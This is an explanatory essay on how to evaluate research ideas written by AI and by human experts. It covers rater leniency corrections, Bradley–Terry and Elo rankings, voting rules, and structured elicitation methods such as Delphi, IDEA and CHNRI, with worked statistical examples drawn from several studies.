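Reviewers rated the AI ideas clearly more novel than the human ones. The system's top-ranked ideas scored slightly higher overall and slightly lower on feasibility, but chance could easily explain both differences.

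The human and AI ideas may still have differed in feasibility. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gap, calculated from each idea's average score, runs from 0.8 points against the AI ideas to 0.3 points in their favour. AI ideas could easily be half a point less feasible than human ones without this study detecting it, and Si and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to settle the question.

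All three groups of ideas, including the experts' own, also have average overall scores below 6, the lowest score for an idea that would get into a major conference.

The reviewers' written reasons are better evidence than their average scores that experts can judge a proposal without results. One reviewer pointed out that a plan treated StereoSet as a set of questions, although it contains only statements. Another noticed that none of the tests in a mathematics proposal involved complicated mathematics. A third wanted to compare the proposed method with simply asking the model to recall relevant facts before it answers, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the method's extra steps helped. Each of these faults would have spoiled the experiment and was visible before anyone ran it. The expected effectiveness score is harder to defend this way because it is a forecast. Si and colleagues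 planned a follow-up in which researchers would carry out some of the ideas.

### Counting reviews, ideas or reviewers

Researchers calculate a p-value to judge whether a gap between two groups could be due to chance. It is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if there were no real difference, and by convention a result below 0.05 counts as significant. The calculation depends on the number of independent observations. Si and colleagues had 298 reviews, but these covered about 130 ideas and came from 79 people, so they ran the test three ways.

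The first analysis counted every review separately. But two reviews of the same idea aren't independent, because a good idea will tend to get high scores from both reviewers. If a hundred people reviewed a single AI idea, we would know very precisely what people thought of that idea, but almost nothing about the system's other ideas.

They then averaged the reviews of each idea and compared the averages for the 49 human ideas with those for the 49 AI ideas. This removes the double counting, but some ideas will still have lower averages just because their reviewers were strict.

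Finally, for each reviewer who had scored both kinds of idea, they subtracted the average score for human ideas from the average for AI ideas. A strict reviewer gives low scores to both, so the strictness cancels. But these differences aren't fully independent either, since several reviewers may have scored the same outstanding idea.

The AI ideas ranked by the system were significantly more novel in all three tests. The excitement scores were less clear:

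| What counts as one observation | Number of observations | AI lead on excitement | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A review | 119 human, 109 AI | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| An idea | 49 human, 49 AI | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| A reviewer | 70 | 0.73 | 0.01 |

AI ideas lead on excitement by nearly the same amount in both rows, but the difference is significant only in the first. This is because the 298 reviews are taken to contain different amounts of evidence in each row.

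If you want to know whether the system's next 49 ideas would also excite people more than the next 49 human ones, the second row is the most relevant, because the ideas are your sample. By that standard, the excitement result is suggestive and the novelty result (p = 0.03) is fairly solid. The third row is more useful if you want to know whether another group of reviewers would prefer the same AI ideas.

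### Objections to the comparison

The human ideas may not have been the experts' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas, which is close to the middle. The AI ideas, however, were selected as the best of about 200 per topic. Si and colleagues acknowledge this, and in July 2024 they generated and stored AI ideas on 23 topics from the call for papers of EMNLP, a language-processing conference, to compare later with the papers the conference accepted.

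I would not call the original comparison unfair, though "AI beats experts" is a poor summary of it.

Testing only the best AI ideas makes sense, because anyone who uses such a system will generate many and keep the best. But the result then compares a filtered batch of AI ideas with the ideas busy researchers could think of in ten days.

The AI ideas were also longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902 for the human ideas. The rewriting step could not fix this, because the model was told not to add or remove content. Length alone is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since the longer ideas did not score higher on feasibility. The AI ideas that Si picked by hand were also about as long as the system's own picks, yet scored half a point higher overall. The study still can't rule out that length inflated the novelty scores, for example if reviewers found something new in the extra material.

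Another objection is that the study covers only prompting, a narrow topic within one field. The host of The Cognitive Revolution thought most criticism of the method somewhat unfair but found this objection more persuasive, since results about prompting may not apply to the harder sciences. Si and colleagues chose prompting because such projects are cheap and quick to carry out. They expect their procedure to work in other fields but concede that the conclusions might differ.

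*All That Glitters is Not Novel* challenges the novelty scores more directly. Experts read 50 research documents written by language models, including four of Si and colleagues' published proposals, with instructions to presume plagiarism and look for the source. They concluded that several ideas previously held up as good examples of AI research were plagiarised. Si and colleagues' reviewers could also search for earlier work, but they had about half an hour per review and no reason to suspect copying. A high novelty score may therefore mean only that the reviewer didn't find the earlier paper. Because all 50 documents came from language models, the exercise doesn't show how many human proposals would be judged plagiarised under the same instructions.

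### Correcting for strict and generous raters

When raters score different ideas, a strict rater can reverse a ranking. Suppose three raters each score two of three ideas:

| | Strict rater | Second rater | Third rater | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea A | 4 | 7 | – | 5.5 |
| Idea B | – | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Idea C | 2 | – | 5 | 3.5 |

Idea B has the highest average, but the only person who read both A and B preferred A. Idea A comes second because the strict rater scored it and did not score B.

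The simplest correction is to compare only scores given by the same person. The second rater puts A one point above B, the third puts B one point above C, and the strict rater puts A two points above C. These differences all fit the order A, B, C. Si and colleagues' third test applies the same principle to groups of ideas instead of single ones.

Organisers can also standardise the scores by subtracting each rater's average from that rater's scores, then dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rater's scores spread. A standardised score of +1 means that the idea scored one standard deviation above the rater's average. In the example this also puts A first, but it makes the strict rater's two-point gap the same size as the second rater's one-point gap. Standardising also assumes that every rater received an equally good batch. A fair rater who got three terrible ideas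 would look strict, and the correction would wrongly raise all three. With only two to seven ideas per reviewer, as in Si and colleagues' study, this could happen often.

A mixed-effects model deals with both problems better by estimating the ideas and the raters together. It treats each score as a sum:

score = general average + quality of the idea + leniency of the rater + chance

In the example, the strict rater gave A and C three points less than their other raters did. The model would attribute some of that gap to strictness and some to chance, because two ideas are little evidence of how strict a rater is, so it would add back less than three points. Adding back more than one point is enough to put A ahead of B.

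For this to work, different raters have to score some of the same ideas. If the strict rater had been the only person to read A and C, nobody could tell whether the scores were low because the rater was strict or because the ideas were bad.

Si and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model to their reviews and still found that the AI ideas scored about 0.76 points higher on novelty than the human ones. They also used the model to estimate how much reviewers differed in leniency. On the overall score, the variance was 1.07 between reviewers and only 0.26 between ideas. A reviewer one standard deviation stricter than average therefore lowered a score by about one point, while an idea one standard deviation better than average raised it by only half a point. Averaging two reviewers reduces the effect of leniency to about 0.7 points, which is still more than the effect of the idea. The estimate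 for ideas is imprecise, but reviewers varied more than ideas on all five scores.

This is a serious problem when ranking individual ideas by their raw average scores. It matters much less when comparing the three groups, because strict and generous reviewers were spread across all of them.

### A Rasch model for biomedical hypotheses

A mixed-effects model of this kind treats the distance from 2 to 3 as equal to the distance from 4 to 5. A Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, doesn't need that assumption. It separates the quality of an idea from the severity of the rater, just as it separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of an exam question.

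*BIODISCO* (Ke, George and colleagues, 2025) used one to analyse expert ratings of hypotheses from BioDisco, an AI system for biomedical research. Four immunologists and five cardiovascular researchers rated ten hypotheses in their own field from 1 to 5 for novelty, relevance, significance and verifiability. The hypotheses came in pairs, each made up of BioDisco's first version and the one it produced after criticising and revising its own work.

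The model places each rating on a hidden continuous scale, with four cut-off points that divide it into the five possible scores. For a given rater, hypothesis and criterion, the position on the hidden scale is

η = β + u + v

where β is how generously experts score that criterion in general, u is the leniency of the rater, and v is how good the hypothesis is on that criterion. The probability of a score of k or lower is

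P(score ≤ k) = Φ(τₖ − η)

where τₖ is the cut-off point above score k, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose the cut-off between 3 and 4 is at 0, and a hypothesis has η = 0.5 with an average rater. The chance of a 4 or 5 is then 69%. With a rater whose leniency is one unit lower, η falls to −0.5 and the chance drops to 31%. The model works backwards from the actual ratings to find the values that fit them best.

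After this correction, experts still rated the revised hypotheses as more novel than the first versions, but did not consistently rate them as more verifiable. Revision lengthened one hypothesis about damaged blood vessels from 21 words to 37 and added several proteins, so the experts may have been responding to a better idea or merely to a more complicated one. The experts did not rate any hypotheses by human scientists, so their scores can't be used to compare BioDisco with a person.

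Ke and colleagues also assume that each rater is equally lenient on all four criteria. A rater who scored novelty harshly but verifiability leniently would violate that assumption, and the violation would be hard to detect with nine raters.

Ke and colleagues state that the experts received the same descriptions of the criteria as their model judge, but those descriptions define scores from 0 to 3, while the experts scored from 1 to 5. A 3 means "strong novelty" in the descriptions but is only the middle of the experts' scale. An expert who followed the descriptions would give a strong hypothesis a 3, and one who followed the scale might give it a 5. The Rasch model would treat the first expert as severe, which would correct only part of the difference, and only if that expert read the scale the same way every time.

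### One-page plans in physics

When every rater scores every idea, a strict rater lowers all the averages equally and so can't change the ranking. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) kept their study small enough to do this in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*. The study covered eight research projects, on subjects such as black holes and laser-cut surfaces. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the subject wrote a one-page plan, and ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote one from the same title, background and goal. Four senior researchers, all authors of the paper, then scored all 32 plans.

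Their rubric has four criteria: clarity, methods, resources, and feasibility, which includes the timeline and risks. It describes each of the five scores. For instance, methods that are "acceptable but basic or overly generic" get a 3, and those that are "incorrect, unworkable, or irrelevant" get a 1. The rubric has no novelty score because people had thought of all eight projects and only the plans differed.

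The human plans averaged 3.52 and the AI plans 3.51, but results differed greatly between projects. The reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight, but the human plan on gravitational waves scored only 2.4. Without it, the human average would have been about 3.7.

Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the human plan's score and the AI plans' lead over the human plan, and conclude that the comparison depends heavily on how much effort each person made. The conclusion is reasonable, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The lead is the AI score minus the human score, so a low human score automatically increases it. If the human and AI scores were unrelated and equally spread out, the correlation would still be about −0.7.

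The reviewers could also usually tell whether a plan was written by AI or a human, correctly identifying 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones. Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT correct the grammar of the human plans but did not rewrite all the plans in one style. The reviewers recorded each guess before they scored the plan, so any opinion they had of AI writing could have affected the score.

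Two model judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, scored the same plans with the same rubric. They gave the human plans about the same scores as the human reviewers did, but scored the AI plans nearly a point higher than the human plans. Correcting for leniency would not remove this gap, because the correction shifts all of a rater's scores by the same amount, and these judges scored only the AI plans leniently.

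## Choosing between two ideas and counting the votes

When raters only have to pick the better of two ideas, their strictness doesn't affect their votes, so nobody has to estimate it and correct for it. The strict rater in the earlier example gave ideas A and C scores of 4 and 2. A generous rater might have given them 9 and 7, but both raters would vote for A.

Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, compare choosing between two pieces of work to judging weight. People give different estimates of one object's weight but agree on which of two is heavier. Education researchers use the method on student essays, with questions as short as "The better writing?", and find that assessors usually need no training. Jones and Davies advise against it for work with right answers, such as spelling tests. They recommend it for qualities that call for a subjective, overall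 judgement, and by that standard it suits research ideas well.

Unlike the weight of an object, the quality of a research idea may not be something everyone recognises. Pairwise comparison removes differences in how raters use a scale, but raters can still differ in taste. Given the same pair, a rater who cares most about novelty and one who cares most about feasibility may vote for different ideas.

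### What a choice leaves out

Forced choices between pairs of ideas measure only relative quality. If all 60 ideas in a batch are bad, the choices will still produce a ranking from 1 to 60, with no indication that a laboratory should pursue none of them.

Organisers can let raters answer "tie" or "both bad", but raters differ in how close two ideas must be to count as tied, much as they differ in how they use scales. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two language-processing researchers each ranked four proposals on ten topics, with ties allowed. In comparisons of one AI system's proposals with the other three, they gave the same verdict 44% of the time and preferred opposite proposals 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one researcher saw a tie and the other had a preference.

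The number of pairs is another difficulty. A batch of n ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 60 ideas make 1,770, but raters don't need to see them all. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons, mostly from education, and found that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. For 60 ideas that means 600 comparisons, with each idea appearing in about 20.

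If raters reread both ideas for every comparison, 600 comparisons take 1,200 readings, while scoring each idea three times takes 180. Ranking small sets takes less reading than comparing separate pairs, because a rater who puts four ideas in order reads only four and settles six pairs. Those six verdicts contain less information than six separate votes, however, because misreading one idea can affect three of them.

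### From votes to ratings

With only some of the pairs compared, counting wins would be unfair to ideas that happened to meet strong rivals. The usual solution is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each idea i a score sᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Two ideas with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. The chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score wouldn't affect it. Comparisons alone therefore can't show whether any of the ideas is good.

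Suppose raters prefer idea A to idea B in 7 votes out of 10. The odds are 7 to 3, and the gap that gives those odds is the natural logarithm of 7/3, or about 0.85. For a gap of 0.85, the formula gives a probability of 0.7.

With more than two ideas, one set of scores can rarely match every result exactly. Suppose raters also prefer B to C in 7 votes out of 10, but prefer A to C in only 6 out of 10. Two gaps of 0.85 would mean that A beats C about 84% of the time, so no set of scores matches all three results. The statistician therefore chooses the scores that make the actual votes most probable. With those scores, each idea's predicted total of wins equals its actual total, which here is 13 for A, 10 for B and 7 for C.

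Jones and Davies describe a simple way to find them. Write w for exp(s), start every idea at w = 1, and repeatedly replace each w with

new wᵢ = (wins of i) / Σⱼ [Nᵢⱼ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)]

where Nᵢⱼ is the number of votes between i and j. After one step A has 13/10 = 1.3, B has 1.0 and C has 0.7. Further steps settle at about 1.52, 1.00 and 0.66, which puts A ahead of B by 0.42 and B ahead of C by the same amount. The model then predicts that A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% and A beats C 70%.

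Many leaderboards convert these scores into Elo points, a unit from chess. On the usual scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so one unit of s equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. The 7-to-3 gap comes to 147 points. The centre of the scale is arbitrary, and many leaderboards put it at 1,000 or 1,500.

Chess federations use Elo differently, adjusting both players' ratings after each game by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was and on a step size the federation chooses. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that rankings made this way depended heavily on such settings. Bradley–Terry has no such settings, but in the same study it was accurate only when all the systems had about the same number of comparisons. For this reason, LMArena, a company that runs a public leaderboard of AI models, gives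 extra weight to models with fewer votes, according to its *Arena-Rank*.

A rating can look precise even when it is based on few votes. If idea A beats idea B by 7 votes to 3, the standard error of the estimated gap between their ratings is 1/√(10 × 0.7 × 0.3), or 0.69. A rough 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.5 to 2.2, so B could still be the better idea.

### Ideation Arena

Chen and colleagues applied the model to research ideas on a large scale. Their platform, Ideation Arena, ranks 24 AI systems. Fourteen are language models working alone, and the other ten are five agent designs, each built once on DeepSeek V3.2 and once on GPT-4o. An agent design is a program that takes a model through several steps, such as drafting, criticism and revision. *Chain of Ideas* (2024) had already used a smaller "Idea Arena" to rank idea-writing systems by pairwise votes, mostly from a model judge,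 with ten researchers as a check.

Chen and colleagues collected 2,191 published computer science papers that propose new methods, choosing them to match the raters' fields. To give every system the same starting point, they supplied the titles and abstracts of the works each paper cites, but not the paper itself. Each system then wrote a proposal from this reading list without internet access. The platform picked two of the proposals at random, hid which systems had written them, and showed them to a rater who had claimed expertise in the topic.

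The 105 raters were computer scientists, from doctoral students to faculty and industry researchers. They cast 6,441 votes, or about 60 each. For each of the five criteria described earlier, including overall quality, they could answer "A Wins", "B Wins", "Tie" or "Both Bad".

Chen and colleagues count both "Tie" and "Both Bad" as half a win for each side, which gives two bad proposals the same credit as two excellent ones. To test whether this mattered, they refitted the model with an imaginary proposal of acceptable quality and counted each "Both Bad" as a loss to it for both sides. The ranking hardly changed (a correlation of 0.999), but raters had seldom chosen "Both Bad", which made up 0.4% of the votes involving the top six systems and 4.5% of those involving the bottom six. An imaginary proposal is still useful for choosing which ideas to pursue, because it marks a point on the scale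 below which an idea isn't good enough.

GPT-5.1 came first for overall quality with 1,294 points. Newer models have since overtaken the ones Chen and colleagues tested, but the comparison between agent designs is still interesting:

| Agent design | Rating with DeepSeek V3.2 | Rating with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 1,099.5 | 829.9 |
| AI-Researcher | 1,276.5 | 971.8 |
| Virtual Scientists | 930.0 | 843.2 |
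| ResearchAgent | 910.6 | 838.9 |
| SciMON | 871.7 | 728.1 |
| MOOSE-Chem | 820.9 | 675.2 |

AI-Researcher, which drafts several directions and develops the best one, raised DeepSeek V3.2's rating by 177 points. Chen and colleagues describe their ratings as standard Elo, which normally means the 400-point scale. On that scale, the gap gives AI-Researcher an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−177/400)), or about 0.73, against the model alone, with a tie counted as half a win. If 11% of votes between the two are ties, the rate across the whole arena, AI-Researcher would win about 68% and lose about 21%.

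Raters judged DeepSeek V3.2's proposals to be worse when it used any of the other four designs. Chen and colleagues had to remove the literature searches that several of these designs depend on, so this was not a fair test of the original versions. AI-Researcher improved the proposals, but it used almost seven times as much text processing per proposal as the model alone.

AI-Researcher also scored higher than DeepSeek V3.2 alone in small trials in biology and physics, with four experts each. The gap was 311 points in biology and 190 in physics, where the two 95% intervals overlap.

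### Stable rankings of systems, unstable verdicts on ideas

Chen and colleagues tested the ranking by dropping a random half of the raters and refitting the model. Across 200 repetitions, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the original. Yet two raters who judged the same pair agreed only about 57% of the time on overall quality.

These results are compatible because each system's rating combines around 540 votes. Jones and Davies give the standard error of a score as 1/√Σp(1 − p), where p is the probability of winning each comparison. This is about 15 Elo points for 540 evenly matched votes and about 21 for half as many. The ratings run from 675 to 1,294, so errors of that size rarely move a system far in the ranking. But the votes can't show which of two systems with nearly equal ratings is better, such as Claude 4.5 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which differ by half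 a point.

An idea would have a standard error of about 78 points with 20 votes and about 350 points with one vote. Most ideas in the arena had no votes, because each reading list led to 24 proposals but received only about three votes on average, which can cover at most six proposals. The leaderboard is therefore good evidence about which system to use, but it provides almost no evidence about which of that system's proposals to carry out.

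The 0.98 correlation is also somewhat inflated, because the original ranking includes the votes of the half-panel being compared with it. If the two halves' errors are independent, a correlation of 0.98 between a half and the whole implies one of about 0.92 between the two halves (2 × 0.98² − 1), which is still high. Kinnear and colleagues describe a more direct check: split the raters into two random groups, fit the model to each group's votes and correlate the scores. They also warn against choosing pairs based on the votes so far, which saves comparisons but inflates the most common estimate of reliability.

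In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write research proposals and compared 60 of them with plans that another model had reconstructed from published papers. Three graduate students with reviewing experience voted on each pair, and the majority decided. If all three gave different answers, the pair counted as a tie. The trained model won 25 comparisons, tied 10 and lost 25.

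The three raters all agreed on only 7% to 12% of pairs when judging soundness, excitement and overall quality. Three people choosing at random between A, B and a tie would all agree 11% of the time, so the even result could mean either that the proposals were equally good or that the raters could not tell which were better. The raters all agreed more often, on 27% to 32% of pairs, when the comparison was with proposals from the same model without the training, as one would expect if those differences were easier to see.

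### Counting votes on a list

A panel with a short list may not need a statistical model at all. It can count votes in one of three simple ways:

- In approval voting, raters mark every idea they would accept, and the idea with the most marks wins.
- In a Borda count, raters put the ideas in order, and each idea gets a point for every idea ranked below it.
- In majority voting by pairs, one idea beats another if more raters rank it higher, and an idea that beats all the others wins.

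Approval voting is the quickest of the three methods and the only one in which raters can reject every idea. But it also makes the result depend on raters' strictness again, because a rater who approves 40 ideas out of 60 has more influence over the shortlist than one who approves two. Organisers can prevent this by giving everyone the same number of approvals, though raters then have to approve ideas they don't like if the batch is poor.

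The Borda count and majority voting use only the order in which each rater ranks the ideas, so a rater's strictness has no effect. The two methods can still pick different winners. Suppose three raters rank the ideas A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats B and C by three votes to two, so A wins by majority. In the Borda count, A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins. Nobody ranks B last, but two of the five raters rank A last. A lab that must put its whole team on one project might reasonably prefer B. A funder with money for twenty projects can include ideas that some experts dislike, and should worry more about rejecting A.

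In a Borda count, a losing idea can change which of the other ideas wins. C loses to both A and B in the example, but if it is removed, A wins by 3 points to 2. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B. This weakness matters especially for generated ideas, because language models produce many near-copies of the same idea, as Si and colleagues found. Organisers who leave the copies in may change the winner without knowing it.

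Majority voting by pairs can fail to produce a winner. Suppose three raters care about different things:

| Rater's priority | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | A | B | C |
| Feasibility | B | C | A |
| Significance | C | A | B |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each rater ranks the ideas consistently, but the majority preferences form a cycle.

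If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, every idea loses to another one, so no idea wins. If the organisers hold the votes one after another and drop the loser each time, the order of the votes decides the winner, and whoever sets that order can choose which idea wins. When A meets B first, A goes through and then loses to C. When B meets C first, A wins in the end, and when C meets A first, B does.

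In the Borda count, all three ideas get 3 points. The Bradley–Terry model also gives them equal scores, because each has three wins and three losses. It therefore predicts even chances in each pair, although the raters decided these pairs by two to one. A tie describes this panel fairly, but the organisers still have to choose an idea.

In approval voting, the winner can depend on how strict one rater is. Suppose the novelty rater approves only A, the feasibility rater approves B and C, and the significance rater approves only C. C wins with two approvals. If the feasibility rater had been a little stricter and approved only B, the three ideas would have tied. Comparisons were supposed to keep a rater's strictness from affecting the result.

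If three raters ranked three ideas at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations (about 6%) would produce a cycle, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Cycles are rarer with real raters because they agree more than random ones would. But a list of 60 ideas contains 34,220 groups of three, so there may well be a cycle somewhere. A cycle in the middle of the list does little harm. If there is one among the top few ideas, the panel has no collective favourite, and the organisers should decide which criterion matters most rather than look for a better counting method.

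Approval voting with a fixed number of approvals is probably good enough for cutting a long list to a shortlist, since small errors near the cut-off matter little. Comparing every pair makes more sense for the last five or six ideas, where the panel has to make fine distinctions and there are at most 15 pairs.

### Preference and quality

A vote records what raters prefer, even if the organisers count carefully. If most computer scientists are too fond of elaborate methods, those methods will win however many computer scientists vote. Chen and colleagues present one proposal from AI-Researcher as a high-quality example. It includes formulas, a training procedure and a forecast that false statements will fall by 40% to 60%. The forecast makes the proposal more detailed, but nobody had run the experiment.

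Length is the easiest such preference to check. Chen and colleagues added a term for length to the Bradley–Terry model, so that part of a proposal's win could be attributed to its length. The adjusted ranking for overall quality correlated at 0.84 with the original, a much bigger change than dropping half the raters caused. The adjustment also penalises systems whose proposals are longer because they are more detailed, so the new ranking isn't necessarily better.

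The best defence of voting is that experts who prefer one research idea to another usually have reasons that others can check, such as a missing control or an earlier study. By contrast, Kinnear and colleagues found that three sets of votes, on coffee, ice cream and pizza, remained unreliable even after more than 100 comparisons per item, probably because people like different things. Chen and colleagues also asked raters which idea they would rather invest their own time and resources in, which is close to the decision a laboratory has to make. The objection that votes only record preferences applies to scores too, since a 7 for excitement is also a preference.

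This defence works only if expert preferences follow something outside the experts' own taste, and there is little evidence of that in these studies. Wang and colleagues trained their model to anticipate the research in later papers, and experts preferred its proposals to those of the untrained version. In the arena, systems whose proposals were closer to the real paper behind each reading list did not rank higher (a correlation of −0.04). But the measure of closeness barely distinguished between proposals. The average similarity was 0.935 between a proposal and the real paper, and 0.933 between two proposals from the same list. Resemblance to a published paper is also a doubtful sign of quality, because a proposal can differ from the paper by being better, or resemble it only by following the same fashions.

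## Voting in rounds: independent rating, discussion and revision

A counting rule treats every vote as final. If a rater overlooks the control group in a proposal, their vote still counts as much as any other, and they never learn of the mistake. Only some voting rounds give the panel a chance to correct such mistakes.

Organisers use elimination rounds to drop the weakest ideas and save raters' time. In a revision round, raters vote again on all the ideas after learning something new, such as other raters' scores or reasons.

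Suppose three raters give an idea 8, 7 and 3, and the 3 comes from the rater who overlooked the control group. The average is 6, so a cut-off of 6.5 would eliminate the idea without anyone discovering the mistake. If the raters compare reasons first, the third might change the 3 to a 7, which would raise the average to 7.3 and keep the idea in. It therefore makes sense to let raters revise their scores before eliminating ideas, at least those near the cut-off. Early rounds should also be lenient, because a later round can still remove a bad idea, whereas wrongful eliminations accumulate over several rounds, just as they do when ideas must meet several minimum scores.

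### Delphi: revision without meeting

The best-known revision procedure is the Delphi method, from the American research organisation RAND. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes it as a series of questionnaires interspersed with "controlled opinion feedback". In the experiment, conducted for the US military, experts had to think like a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs would cut American munitions output by a set amount (purpose quoted in Skulmoski, 2007).

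*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version of the Delphi method with four questionnaires. Each expert answers alone. The organisers then work out the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers, and invite anyone outside it to defend their answer or reconsider. The experts see a summary of the group's answers but not who gave each one. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists this anonymity as one of the method's three essential features, along with repeated rounds of feedback and a final group answer expressed as a statistic, such as a median.

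Suppose eight raters score the feasibility of a research proposal as 2, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 9. The middle half of the scores runs from 4.5 to 6.5, so the organisers ask the raters who gave 2, 4, 7 and 9 for their reasons. The rater who gave 2 explains that the dataset in the plan does not exist. Everyone reads this explanation without knowing whether a professor or a first-year student wrote it, then scores the proposal again.

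The weakness of this arrangement is that raters can avoid work by agreeing. Raters in the middle don't have to explain their scores, and the rater who gave 2 can avoid writing a defence by moving to 5. Scores may then converge because the outliers got tired. In the bomb experiment, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the seven experts began with estimates from 50 to 5,000 bombs and ended between 167 and 360. The ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest fell from 100 to about 2, but nobody could check whether the final range was right. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, argued against using Delphi until experiments had established its principles.

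### IDEA: discussion between two private estimates

The IDEA protocol keeps the private answers but lets the experts talk. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, wrote it up for conservation scientists, who often need numbers that nobody has measured. They recommend 10 to 20 experts with varied backgrounds, and set out these steps:

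1. At an opening meeting, the organisers explain the questions. From then until the discussion, experts may consult anyone except each other.
2. Each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how sure they are that the truth lies between the two limits.
3. An analyst puts everyone's limits on the same footing and sends the group a graph of all the answers, labelled with codenames.
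4. A facilitator leads a discussion of the differences, for instance by asking what could make the true value very high.
5. Each expert privately answers again, and the analyst averages the second answers.

For example, an expert might estimate that two doctoral students would need 10 weeks for a proposed experiment, with limits of 8 and 16 weeks, and be 60% sure that the true figure lies between those limits. To compare this with other answers at 80% confidence, the analyst multiplies each limit's distance from the best guess by 80/60, which gives a range of about 7 to 18 weeks.

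The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test people's reasoning, not to produce a consensus. Hemming and colleagues also advise holding back background material until after the first answers, because experts tend to stay close to any number they have just read. An organiser of idea ratings could likewise hold back a list of related papers until after the first round.

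In their worked example, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. The average fell from 10.16 before discussion to 0.32 after it, and the true value was 0.14. Only three experts changed their answers, and most of the improvement came from one of them, whose high first estimate had pulled up the average. Every other expert had started at 0.50 or below, so the median of the first answers was already 0.50 or less.

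The protocol suits some criteria for research ideas much better than others, because Hemming and colleagues restrict it to questions of fact and exclude value judgements. A group could estimate how long an experiment would take or whether an idea would beat an existing method, but not judge how exciting the idea is or how to weigh novelty against feasibility. The protocol is also slow. One group needs two to six weeks to answer at most 20 to 30 questions, which might cover two dozen ideas with one question each.

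### CHNRI: many experts, no discussion

For much longer lists, health researchers have the CHNRI method, named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative. Igor Rudan led its development in 2005 and 2006. In *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, Rudan (2025) calls it the most widely used way of setting priorities in health research.

The managers of an exercise first set the context, such as the region, the disease and how soon the research should bring benefits, and choose the criteria. The five standard criteria are whether the research could answer its question, whether it would lead to an effective treatment or programme, whether people could afford and deliver that programme, how much disease it could prevent, and whether it would make health fairer. Dozens of experts then send in their best ideas, and the managers merge duplicates into a list of 100 to 200. The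 experts score the whole list, including their own ideas. They answer yes or no for each idea on each criterion, or leave the answer blank if they don't know enough. Some exercises also allow "informed maybe".

If 30 of 40 experts say yes, the idea scores 75% on that criterion. The overall score is the average across criteria, and funders or members of the public can give some criteria more weight. The average can hide a disqualifying low score. An idea that scores 20% for answerability and 95% on each of the other four criteria still averages 80%.

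CHNRI has one round for collecting ideas and one for scoring them, but none for revising the scores. Scorers don't see each other's answers before scoring, so nobody can dominate, but a misreading stays in the data. The method relies on having many scorers to dilute such errors. One mistaken answer changes a criterion score by two percentage points when there are 50 scorers, and by 17 when there are six, as in the first national exercise, in South Africa. Rudan reports that rankings become very stable at 45 to 55 scorers. The five exercises that the World Health Organization ran on child deaths had 13 to 45 scorers each.

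Those exercises also led to a kind of elimination round, in which the WHO asked representatives of funding agencies to rank the researchers' top ten ideas for each of five causes of child death. The funders' preferences often differed from the researchers', but the funders could not consider any idea that the researchers had ranked below tenth.

### Discussion in pairs: the TASTE study

The TASTE study, which Baig and colleagues published in August 2026, is the most detailed test of rating revision for model-written research ideas. They wanted a set of expert verdicts on AI safety proposals that was reliable enough to test model judges against.

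Raters saw only proposals that had passed two rounds of selection. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each of 45 research questions. A model grader kept the best of every four, which left 20 per question, and an AI agent with some human guidance then picked three of these for quality and variety. After further editing, the 135 remaining proposals were about 280 words each.

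Baig and colleagues recruited ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience and assigned four of them to each question. The four read the three proposals side by side and scored them alone. They could rank two proposals as roughly equal, and they rated their confidence in the whole set as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in two pairs, after which each researcher could privately revise their scores. The two pairs never talked to each other, so each could serve as a check on the other.

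Each of the four researchers spent 90 minutes working alone and 60 minutes in discussion to cover five questions. That is ten minutes per researcher for each proposal, or 40 minutes of expert time per proposal, somewhat less than in Si and colleagues' study.

The overall score runs from 1 to 5, and the rubric ties each number to the kind of author who might have proposed the idea:

| Score | Meaning |
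|---|---|
| 5 | An experienced full-time researcher could have proposed it |
| 4 | A research fellow on a good day |
| 3 | An idea a research fellow might pitch over lunch |
| 2 | Surprisingly good for a language model, but weak for a person |
| 1 | A typical language model's idea |

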